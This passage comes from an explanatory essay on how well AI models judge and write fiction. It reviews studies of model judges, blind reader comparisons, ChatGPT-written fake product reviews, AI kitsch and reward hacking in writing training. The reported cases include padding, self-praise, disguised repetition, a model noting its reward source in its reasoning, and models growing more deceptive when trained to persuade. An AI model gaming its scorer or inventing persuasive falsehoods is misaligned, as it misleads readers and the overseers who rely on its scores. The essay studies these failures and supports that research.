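This supports Shevlin's point that people have similar weaknesses. If a label can change how good a story seems, then a false sign of quality can mislead human readers too. Their mistake is more understandable than a high rating for nonsense, because an author's name is real evidence about a book and readers who rely on it are often right. But they need that evidence much less once they have read the whole story.

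The label effect and the model judge's preference for AI stories have different causes. Tutone and colleagues removed all information about authorship, so their judge must have responded to the writing itself, while readers in the Villanova study responded partly to the labels. Comparing ratings from people who see labels with ratings from a model that does not would therefore exaggerate how differently they judge the texts.

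### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Two models can disagree with each other as much as with people. *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, a post on a forum for AI developers, describes an informal test in which one person and several models looked for literary techniques in 100 scenes. All the models used the same definitions. For a technique the post calls materialised metaphor, the person found 9 examples, Grok found none, Gemini found about 2, ChatGPT 5.5 found 40 and Claude Fable 5 found 78.

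None of the four models agreed with the person more often than chance about which scenes contained the technique. On another technique, a contradiction in atmosphere, Claude and ChatGPT did somewhat better, scoring 0.27 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The post concludes that the definition may be part of the problem, which is plausible given that four models using the same definition produced counts between 0 and 78. There was also only one human reader, and other people might not have found the same 9 scenes. Even so, a study that uses a single model to count literary techniques may be reporting that model's threshold for what counts as one.

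Tutone and colleagues' results may also depend on their use of ratings, since their judge gave so many perfect scores. Making the judge choose between two stories would prevent it from giving both full marks. This might reveal distinctions that the ratings hide, but the judge might still favour AI writing.

The close-reading results are more consistent. The leading models from different companies got similar scores, and adding about fifteen worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. Fine-tuning did not close the gap either. The models that Saakyan and colleagues trained on the writers' judgements did worse than the large reasoning models without this training.

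Repeating a test can change its result even when the model and the prompt stay the same. In Moëll's first run, weakening all the features together seemed to cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses from weakening each one separately. Over five runs, the combined loss was smaller than that sum. Vocabulary still had a small effect, and structure and voice still had large ones.

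## Blind comparisons: what readers prefer and what that shows

Some novelists are poor critics, and a model that judges writing badly might still write well. Researchers use blind comparisons to test a model's writing, asking readers to choose between two texts without knowing who wrote either. When readers often choose the AI text, their choices alone do not show that the system understands what they value.

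### Imitations of fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the work of 28 trained writers with that of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models that are now several generations old. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts degree at a leading American creative-writing programme. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose their questions to fit the results.

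The writers and the models had the same task: to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another of the author's passages. One summary described a dinner party at which Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's character Ifemelu, emboldened by white wine, talks frankly about race.

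Readers then saw one human imitation and one AI imitation and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

For the second half of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all of them living. They cut each author's books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the original excerpt. They left the passages that the readers would see out of the training data.

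The main results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If a share *p* of choices goes to the AI text, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human text are the inverse. The ratio of the two is therefore a square:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

After fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio for writing quality was 1.87, which means that they chose the AI text 58% of the time. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these shares for the AI text:

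| Readers | Question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the experts clearly preferred the human writers, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. The experts' preference for it on quality was modest, between about 52% and 63% given the study's margin of error. The first column covers three models and 50 authors and the second one model and 30 authors, so the columns differ in more than fine-tuning.

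General readers disagreed a great deal about individual pairs. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement, their agreement on writing quality was 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. Their 70% therefore reflects a general leaning towards the AI text and falls far short of Hume's joint verdict of good critics.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed how experts and an earlier group of 131 general readers explained their choices in writing. The general readers mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and what a particular image or sentence contributed to the meaning. A model could win over the general readers with smooth prose, but the experts' preference is harder to explain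 this way.

### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' minds

Without fine-tuning, the models wrote in a recognisable style that the experts disliked. Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, for example, was full of clichés and oddly poetic, although Díaz is known for mixing Spanish, English and slang. The fine-tuned model used that mixture, with some wit, and the experts preferred its imitation to the human one.

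Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the change with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It identified 97% of the AI excerpts before the models were fine-tuned on the authors' books, but only 3%, or about one of the 30, afterwards. Before fine-tuning, the experts were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as typical of AI, but this link largely disappeared afterwards.

Clichés explain part of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. The researchers had Claude list possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of them separately checked the list and kept only the phrases both considered clichés. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Adding two other features of style raised the first figure to about 25%, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

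Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to readers' preferences, although the researchers could use only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned what good prose is from two books. It had probably learned much of what it needed in its original training, and the later training that made it a polite assistant had steered it towards safer prose. On this explanation, fine-tuning mainly changed the model's aim and left its knowledge much as it was. The experiment does not prove this, since an author's style may simply be easy to learn from a small sample.

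The fine-tuned models learned to predict what each author would write, but nobody told them which sentences in the books were good. The books already reflected their authors' choices, so a model could reproduce the results of Díaz's judgement without being able to make the same judgement about a new kind of story.

### Fake reviews

A model can also produce a convincing text and then fail to recognise it. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested this with 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half from product descriptions.

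The researchers studied thousands of real reviews and used them to write detailed instructions for the model. They told it to vary the length, add spelling mistakes, especially to two-star and three-star reviews, and include personal memories that would suggest real use. They then asked 288 people in Britain to decide whether each review was real or fake. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, although their confidence was considerably higher than their accuracy. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the fakes.

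Seven leading models of early 2025 did no better, with accuracies from 35.6% to 50%. Half of the reviews were real, so Grok-3 scored 50% by calling all of them real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, judged each review three times and called its own work fake in only one of 75 verdicts.

People and models also made different mistakes. People distrusted enthusiastic, highly rated reviews, apparently because they seemed too good to be true. The models were more likely to label long, detailed reviews as real, which made them more accurate on real reviews and less accurate on fake ones.

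Meng and colleagues conclude that the models are now better at producing such reviews than at detecting them. A model's ability to write a review therefore doesn't prove that it could judge the same review. If o1 understood what makes a review convincing, one might expect it to notice its own tricks, but the people who wrote the instructions had worked out many of those tricks, including where to put the spelling mistakes.

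Detecting a fake is also different from judging its quality. Even a forger who understands painting could not pick out their own perfect forgery once someone had mixed it in with the originals. It would be fairer to test a model's understanding by asking it which of two fake reviews more people would believe.

The fake reviews in the experiment described experiences with products that o1 had never touched, and people believed most of them. Even if a film review sounds as if its writer watched the film closely and was moved by it, readers would have just as little reason to conclude that the writer did either.

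### What makes something kitsch

Readers may also like a text for qualities that have little to do with artistic value. Painters and art dealers in Munich began using the word "kitsch" around 1870 for cheap artistic goods. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) uses the idea to explain why AI writing often does well in blind comparisons but strikes many people as hollow. The paper takes three criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka.

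Kitsch appeals to emotions that most people share and feel without much reflection, such as love, grief, nostalgia or patriotism. These feelings come from its subject. Someone who keeps an Eiffel Tower magnet on the fridge is fond of it because of a happy trip to Paris, and how well the magnet depicts the tower hardly matters.

Kitsch is also competent but conventional in form, so people recognise the subject at once. A toddler's copy of the *Mona Lisa* is not competent enough to be kitsch. A maker of kitsch in 1900 would not have invented cubism, because cubism would have confused the customers. Other artists have to take such risks first, and makers of kitsch can adopt the style once it is familiar.

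Finally, kitsch has little artistic value, even if it is beautiful. Art can change or enrich how people see its subject, whereas kitsch evokes feelings they already had. This criterion is the hardest to test, since people who think beauty is all that matters in art would not accept it.

### The argument from training to kitsch

Klinge and colleagues argue that current training methods lead almost inevitably to kitsch. Their argument can be put in five steps:

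1. A model that learns to predict text favours the words and themes that were common in its training text.
2. Its writing therefore tends to be competent and conventional, and to use broad emotions, which are more common in that text than unusual ones.
3. Training on human preferences then rewards whatever people like.
4. The model has no artistic intention of its own to work against these pressures.
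5. So when it writes without a human collaborator, it produces kitsch.

The software that picks each token can add to the effect. One common method keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens at each step, which makes some surprising choices impossible.

The first premise needs a qualification, because predicting likely text does not always lead to conventional writing. The most probable next word depends on what comes before it. After a page of conventional romance, it may be part of a cliché, but after a page of Tulathimutte, it is more likely to be a word Tulathimutte would write. The fine-tuned models in the study of 50 authors also learned by predicting text, and their prose had fewer clichés than before fine-tuning.

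Klinge and colleagues could reply with their point that kitsch borrows its style from more original artists. Their example of AI kitsch is a poem in the manner of Lord Byron, which owes much of its emotional effect to the real Byron. By that standard, an excerpt in Tulathimutte's style could be kitsch however strange its sentences are. But the human writers in the study had the same task, so their excerpts would be kitsch too, and the way developers train language models could not then explain the kitsch.

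The effect of training on human preferences depends on whose preferences are used. A reward model that learns from a broad public will favour broad appeal. Li and colleagues used professional screenwriters, who might mark down a sentimental ending that the public enjoys. Their preferences would push the model towards different writing, although screenwriters have conventions of their own.

The premise about intention is more difficult. Klinge and colleagues support it by saying that a model only samples from probabilities and has no inner life. But sampling is how words are picked, not what determines their probabilities, and the experiments on rhyme found that some models choose the end of a line before writing it. Choosing a rhyme in advance is still far from having something to say. However, if a lack of intention were enough to make a text kitsch, nobody would need to read the text to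 judge it, and an experiment with readers would be irrelevant to that part of the argument.

### Ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues ran such an experiment. They chose ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition, making sure some were more kitschy than others. GPT-4o summarised the theme of each in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In one winning entry, a man drinks on a park bench, and we learn that he once shouted his daughter's name in a playground full of frightened parents. In GPT-4o's version, a drunken father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and at the end resolves to "honor her memory by trying to change himself".

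In a pilot study, 60 people chose the kitschier story in each of several pairs, and 50.7% of their votes went to the AI story. The participants had defined kitsch in very different ways, so this nearly even split may not mean that the stories were equally kitschy. The main study therefore gave 101 new participants four definitions and asked each to choose one and apply it. They also said which story in each pair they had enjoyed more.

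| Chosen definition of kitsch | People | Judgements that the AI story was kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more, if the human story seemed kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more, if the AI story seemed kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
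| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Overall, readers found the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of judgements. The first two definitions match Kulka's first two criteria, and the people who chose them mostly found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Readers also enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of comparisons, whichever definition they had chosen. Those who defined kitsch as easy to take in tended to enjoy the AI story more when they found it kitschier. They may have liked the stories because they were easy, which fits other psychological research in which people preferred things they could process quickly.

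The people who defined kitsch as bad art usually said that the human story was kitschier, meaning that they thought the competition winner was the worse piece of writing. Klinge and colleagues set this definition aside because it does not come from the academic literature, which is reasonable for deciding whether the AI stories are kitsch in Kulka's sense. But it means that the experiment supports only part of their case. It shows that GPT-4o's stories relied more on stock emotions and were easier to take in, but not that they had less artistic value. The readers who came closest to judging quality tended to favour the AI stories.

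The method may also have encouraged sentimental stories. The summary of the story about the father mentions his "heartbreaking guilt and despair" but none of the details that made the original unusual. A person who had to write 450 words from that summary might also have added a stuffed lion. The experiment needed a third set of stories, written by people who had seen only the summaries, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the assignment.

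The stories all came from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also cannot show that kitsch is an almost necessary result of training. After fine-tuning on authors' books, GPT-4o wrote excerpts that trained writers preferred to their colleagues' work. The sentimental stories were what it wrote by default from a short prompt, and it may have been able to write much better ones.

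### From preference to understanding

Readers' choices are not random, so if people keep preferring a system's writing, something in the system must respond to qualities they value. This supports the case for understanding, because it counts against the idea that the system only strings together plausible words. But several things besides understanding could make readers prefer a text.

The fine-tuned models competed with other people's imitations of Han Kang and Díaz, not with the novelists' own writing. The researchers also supplied the content of every passage, so neither the people nor the models had to decide what should happen. The models had an advantage because they had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers' instructions contained 20 excerpts. The result is good evidence that a model can work out how an author would write a given scene, but much weaker evidence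 that it could judge whether the scene belonged in the book.

Short excerpts also make the task easier. In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz in which readers chose between short human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI writing. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, objected that isolated passages do not need sustained coherence, and suggested that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. Feature films and novels depend on that coherence. An excellent scene can still ruin the ending by revealing a secret too early, and a comparison of 450-word excerpts would not show this.

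How the texts are selected and edited can also affect a blind comparison. For the quiz, the newspaper asked AI to choose a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post, points out that Claude therefore chose the human samples too, and that not all of them were especially good. In the study of 50 authors, the researchers generated a new excerpt if the fine-tuned model had copied a phrase from a book or left out part of the content. They then had GPT-4o correct any mistakes, awkward phrases and logical inconsistencies, and they describe no similar correction of the human excerpts. They did not pick the best of many attempts, so these steps probably do not explain the whole result, but they may have removed some of the faults that would have revealed a lack of judgement.

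Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to each of 16 Czech poems and did not edit the results. The 126 readers correctly guessed whether a stanza was human or AI only 45.8% of the time, and on average they liked the AI stanzas at least as much as the human ones. They gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were by AI. The belief may have lowered the ratings, or readers may have attributed stanzas they disliked to AI. The Villanova experiment, which assigned labels at random, is better evidence that the belief itself affects ratings.

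AI writing can therefore do well without editing, but the average rating hides some failures. In one of the original poems, by Marie Iljašenko, two old acquaintances meet in a jellyfish museum. The poem is in free verse, and its dead jellyfish may allude to a nearby war memorial. GPT-4.5 kept to the meeting but continued the poem in rhyme, with the cliché of time stopping as two people look into each other's eyes. A reader who saw only that stanza might enjoy it without knowing that the poem it continued was in free verse.

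A defender of the models can object that people also decide whether a novelist understands storytelling by reading her work, without examining her brain. If the experts' votes prove nothing about the model, it is hard to see why they should prove anything about the writers who lost to it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI texts, and many said they no longer trusted their ability to recognise good writing. Some decided that the process and intention behind a text are what matter. They may be right, but it would be unfair to apply that standard only to the models.

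The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a kind of proof from models that nobody demands from people. However, one winning excerpt would not show that a human writer understood storytelling either. A teacher who suspected a student of copying would ask her why she had cut a particular line, or give her a weak scene to improve. Editors have usually put such questions to published novelists for years. Models can be tested in the same way, and their results so far are less impressive than their prose. Leading models were poor at finding the phrases that professional writers thought did not work, and a model judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

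Researchers could also make the comparisons more demanding by using readers with different tastes. Klinge and colleagues found people whose enjoyment rose with kitsch and others who rejected anything they considered kitsch. A model could write two versions of the same story, one for each group, without seeing examples of stories that either group had liked. If each group preferred its own version, the model would have shown some knowledge of which changes help and for whom. A system that had learned only to please the average reader could distinguish the two assignments only by the wording of the request.

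## What happens when a model is trained to raise a score

A reward model only approximates readers' judgement, so it overrates some texts. This does limited harm when developers only use the scores to compare finished texts. But when they train another model on the scores, the training favours overrated texts as well as those that deserve their scores. This is Goodhart's law applied to AI writing, and simple arithmetic shows that the harm can be mild or severe.

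### Two worked cases of Goodhart's law

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts of a review and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the draft's real quality plus a random error:

score = quality + error

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts has an expected score of about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to a high score. The expected quality of that draft is therefore about 1.8, and the other half of its expected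 score comes from error.

The winning draft is still far better than one chosen at random, which has an expected quality of 0, but a judge who made no errors would have found one with a quality of about 2.5. With 10,000 drafts, the winner's expected score rises to about 5.4 and its expected quality to about 2.7. The score exaggerates the improvement, but quality does keep rising as the selection gets tougher.

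The result is worse if the reward model's error depends on something the writing model can control. Let L be the excess length of a review. Excess length lowers the quality, but the reward model gives extra credit for it:

quality = 10 − L²

score = 10 − L² + 4L

| Excess length L | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |

Training to raise the score will lengthen the review until L = 2, where the score peaks. The score rises from 10 to 14, while the quality falls from 10 to 6. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. The second unit of excess length does most of the damage, lowering the quality by three points while raising the score by only one. Stopping early would help, but the developer would need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

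A real model usually starts with plenty to improve, so quality rises with the score at first, then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made an early measurement of this effect with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Researchers still look for the same sign of reward hacking, which is a reward model's score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality declines.

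### Padding and self-praise

The example about length is close to what happens in practice. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a base model with 32 billion parameters to write, mostly in Chinese. In one version of the experiment they used an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score. The trained model wrote long responses and added explanations of how well they met the user's request, sometimes when they did not meet it at all. The researchers compared it with a model trained by their own method and with one that had only learned from examples:

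| Training | Mean length of response | Mean length of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Method of Jia and colleagues | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 1,251 | 125 |

When a model was trained with the ordinary reward model, explanation took up 22% of its average response, compared with less than 5% under the new method. Some of its responses also turned into unreadable gibberish. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public test in which another model grades the writing. That was the highest score in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. The grading model apparently overrated bad writing, as the GPT models did when they gave high ratings to Heilig's nonsense. On a private test, with a scoring model that Jia and colleagues found to agree well with people, the model trained with the ordinary reward model scored 2.83 and the one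 trained by the new method scored 3.84.

The new method replaces the single score with a comparison. A judge model reads two responses to the same request, writes down what a good response to that request would need, criticises both and gives each a score out of 10. The researchers trained this judge by rewarding it when it gave the higher score to the response people had preferred.

The software then trains the writing model by comparing the model's own responses. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt, and the software picks one at random as a reference. A response gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. The reference always comes from the current model, so the standard rises as the model improves. The software also discards a prompt if the result is too one-sided, such as 13 wins to 3 losses in a group of 16, because the judge may be overreacting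 to a superficial feature of the reference, which the writing model could learn to copy.

This method almost removed the padding, but the evidence that people preferred the results is weaker. Human evaluators compared two versions of a different model, which had been trained on examples before reinforcement learning. Over 166 prompts, they preferred the new method 28 times and the ordinary reward model 18 times, and rated the other 120 comparisons equal. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also changed the judge and the training algorithm together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

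On a set of cultural and creative writing, the new judge agreed with people's preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. But the ordinary model's mistakes were apparently easier for a model in training to exploit. A reward model's accuracy on finished texts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once another model trains on its scores.

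### Disguised repetition and impressive words

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write thousands of words when a task called for it, so in *LongWriter-Zero* they needed to discourage padding without dropping the reward for length. They combined rewards for length, quality and format. For the length reward, a separate model estimates a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A response within the range gets 1, and the reward falls steadily on either side, so 1,350 words would get 0.5.

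Excess length no longer raised the writing model's score, but the model found other ways to raise it. It sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with slightly altered wording, which the checks for repetition missed. The quality reward came from a second model, trained on human preferences, that scored certain sophisticated-sounding words too highly, and the writing model inserted these words where the meaning did not need them. It also often used stock openings such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well.

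Wu and colleagues responded by adding stricter checks on structure and a detector for repeated patterns as well as repeated sentences. They report that these changes greatly reduced the most common exploits but did not eliminate them. They give no figures for how often each exploit occurred before or after.

The training still seems to have improved the writing. Three human annotators compared the model's responses with those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and favoured the smaller model's overall. The automatic results are harder to trust. The model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, the best in the researchers' comparison, but gibberish scored 8.87 on the same test. The judge in their other main test was Qwen2.5-72B, the model from which they had built the quality reward, so the judge and the reward may have shared some flaws.

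One of the sample stories contradicts itself, a fault that the rewards did not prevent. The request was for a very frightening ghost story of 400 words with "clear logic". The narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by a mother who hummed lullabies, then explains that the mother died giving birth to the narrator. Before writing the story, the model had written a plan that included a step for checking logical inconsistencies. The story also has too many similes, such as a fridge that hums "like a giant insect" and a silence that falls "like a guillotine". One story proves little, but the researchers chose this one to show what the model could do.

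### Penalties that change during training

Designers can write checks in advance only for the exploits they expect. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) therefore added penalties during training. They used about 12,400 story prompts and a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories.

Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the latest stories along with their scores. It looks for flaws that appear in the high-scoring stories and describes each one precisely enough for another model to check. A smaller judge model then compares every new story with the list of penalties. The reward becomes

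reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list once no new story triggers it, and it can return later. The reward model is still the main standard of quality, so the penalties only have to correct its mistakes. Even an inexact penalty can be useful. In the worked case about length, a penalty of 2L would remove only half of the undeserved credit, but the score would then peak at L = 1, where the quality is 9 instead of 6.

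GLM 5.2 found 15 exploits in the stories. One was circular dialogue that only sounds profound, as when one character says "I want to die" and another answers "You are dead." In other stories, a villain gave up his whole view of the world after a short speech, or the stakes grew until a sheep was all that prevented the destruction of a continent. Some stories revealed at the end that the hero's guilty secret had saved many lives, and some continued for paragraphs after the climax, repeating their emotional points. Several of these exploits are typical of kitsch. Others are plain failures, such as broken phrases and stray characters from other scripts mid-sentence.

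Baldo and colleagues also trained a model on the reward model alone, without penalties. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. They measured quality with a separate test in which a model judge rates 96 stories on 22 criteria, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best test score during training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
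| Test score at the end | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the model got a higher score from the reward model but a lower one on the test, as Goodhart's law predicts. The penalties raised the best test score and reduced the later decline from 4.1 points to 1.6.

These figures probably overstate the improvement in the stories, because GLM 5.2 was also the judge in the test. The penalties may have taught the writing model to avoid whatever GLM 5.2 rates poorly, and no human readers compared the stories. In a parallel experiment on a mental-health counsellor's replies, the researchers repeated the test with two other judges, and the penalties improved the results with both. This makes it less likely that the gains on stories came only from the way GLM 5.2 judges.

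Some of the penalties could also punish good writing. One is for repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain, and another is for including formatted documents such as logs and ledgers. But a refrain can hold a story together, and *Dracula* consists largely of letters and diaries. As Sibley argued, the same feature can strengthen one work and weaken another. Baldo and colleagues recognise that a habit may be harmless in one text and a problem only when it appears in most of them. However, their judge scores each story separately and subtracts the same amount whether the habit is rare or common.

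### Whether a better reward model would be enough

In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by correcting the reward model's mistakes. They made about 15,000 new pairs of replies, each with one high-scoring reply that contained none of the known exploits and another that contained at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples and trained a new reward model to prefer the clean replies.

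A model trained on the new reward model exploited it too. Its score kept rising while the quality of its replies first improved and then declined. Most of the exploits were new. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on a test set, 78.5% and 78.6%. Retraining had apparently closed the known loopholes but left others. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with stories, where quality is harder to define, but there is no obvious reason why stories would have fewer loopholes.

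The reward model from Li and colleagues, which gives reasons for its verdicts, might be harder to exploit. On a test set of 500 pairs of stories, its verdicts matched those of professional screenwriters 68% of the time. The researchers report that a model trained with it wrote better stories overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its verdicts differed from the screenwriters' in the other 32% of cases, so a model could still find many ways to raise its score without writing better stories.

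Part of the training data for this reward model came from language models instead of screenwriters. Li and colleagues had several leading models compare pairs of stories, and kept only the pairs on which all the models agreed, whichever story came first. This removes careless or inconsistent verdicts, but not preferences that the models share. If they all favour the polished style of AI writing, as the model judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues did, the reward model would learn that preference too.

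### Training a model to win over an audience

In the experiments on stories and reviews, the reward model was a poor substitute for readers. A different problem can arise even if the score measures an audience's choices fairly well. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

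The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each with a different personality. Each simulated person read two versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the models on the versions the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts, so they learned from the audience's reasons as well as its choices.

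The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version. They used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content, and had people confirm that these checks were accurate. The results with text feedback were:

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Type of falsehood | Share of texts before training | Share of texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
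| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One post, for example, inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled from a low level, but more than 95% of its posts still contained none.

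The paper's abstract makes the link between success and dishonesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. Within a single training run, the link was weaker. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became more popular as their disinformation declined. Training for popularity often made the models less truthful, but greater success did not always come with more dishonesty.

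El and Zou also tested sales pitches on people, using pitches from Llama trained with text feedback. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained model's pitch 520 times (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience. The model had therefore learned something that persuades real people and was not just exploiting quirks of GPT-4o-mini.

This differs from padding a review with self-praise because the training achieved its goal, if that goal was to be chosen. Truthfulness suffered because it was not part of the score. A system trained to write film synopses that attract viewers could succeed and still misdescribe the films. It would have learned about one kind of success, getting audiences to choose a film in the first place, while undermining another, since people who expected a different film may not enjoy the one they get.

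Averaged over the two models, text feedback produced slightly more wins than training on choices alone, by 0.1 percentage points in sales, 0.7 in elections and 0.8 on social media. This is weak evidence that learning an audience's reasons, by predicting what people think of a text, helps a model to please them. Text feedback did not make the models more honest on average.

### Ignorance of quality or knowledge of the scorer

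A model that pads its reviews may be unable to distinguish padding from substance, or it may be able to and add the padding because it scores well. The padded review looks the same in either case.

Reward hacking in the writing experiments is stronger evidence that the reward model lacks judgement than that the writing model does. When the reward model gives a higher score to a review that ends by praising itself, it treats a false sign of quality as a real one, so it fails one of the four parts of the working test of understanding. The writing model learns from the mistaken score, but it may not have made the same mistake itself.

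Reward hacking does not require the writing model to have any information about the scorer. When a story scores well, training makes everything in it more probable, including parts that did not raise the score. If a few early stories set in space happened to score well, the word "galactic" could spread without the model learning why those stories succeeded. The broken phrases and stray characters may have spread in the same way, since they probably did not raise the scores themselves.

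A model can also exploit a scorer because it has learned about the scorer's weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models. The flaws in its responses came from that training, so they are no evidence that it could not recognise a better response. The models in the writing experiments may be different, because nobody set out to teach them a scorer's biases.

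One finding from Baldo and colleagues might show that their model had learned whom it was writing for. The story prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. The model reasons in writing before it starts a story. When it was trained without penalties, the share of this reasoning that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model scored only the finished stories, so it never rewarded the mention directly. The model may have used the name to work out what the forum's readers enjoy. The mention could also have spread by accident, because it occurred alongside stories that scored well. An experimenter could find out by deleting the forum's name from the reasoning and checking whether the stories change.

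A more general test would change the task and leave out the scorer. The experimenter could ask a model that pads its reviews to cut the weakest paragraph from one of them, without mentioning padding. If the model cut the self-praise, it could recognise its own fault. If it cut the only paragraph about the acting, it probably could not. The experimenter should give the same task to a copy of the model saved before the training. If both copies found the padding equally well, the training had changed the model's aim but not its knowledge. If only the earlier copy found it, the training had damaged the model's judgement, which seems likely for a model that has started to write gibberish.

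Some language models can recognise many of these faults when asked to look. GLM 5.2 identified the hollow dialogue, sudden conversions and overlong endings from the stories and their scores. But its instructions explained that the reward model might be favouring bad habits, and a different model had written the stories. It may also be easier to notice that a story continues long after its climax than that a phrase fails in its context. GPT-5 did poorly at the second task when Saakyan and colleagues tested it. Even so, if one language model can describe such faults well enough for another to check, a model that commits them may also be able to recognise them.

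## Systems that forecast or make films, and how they have fared

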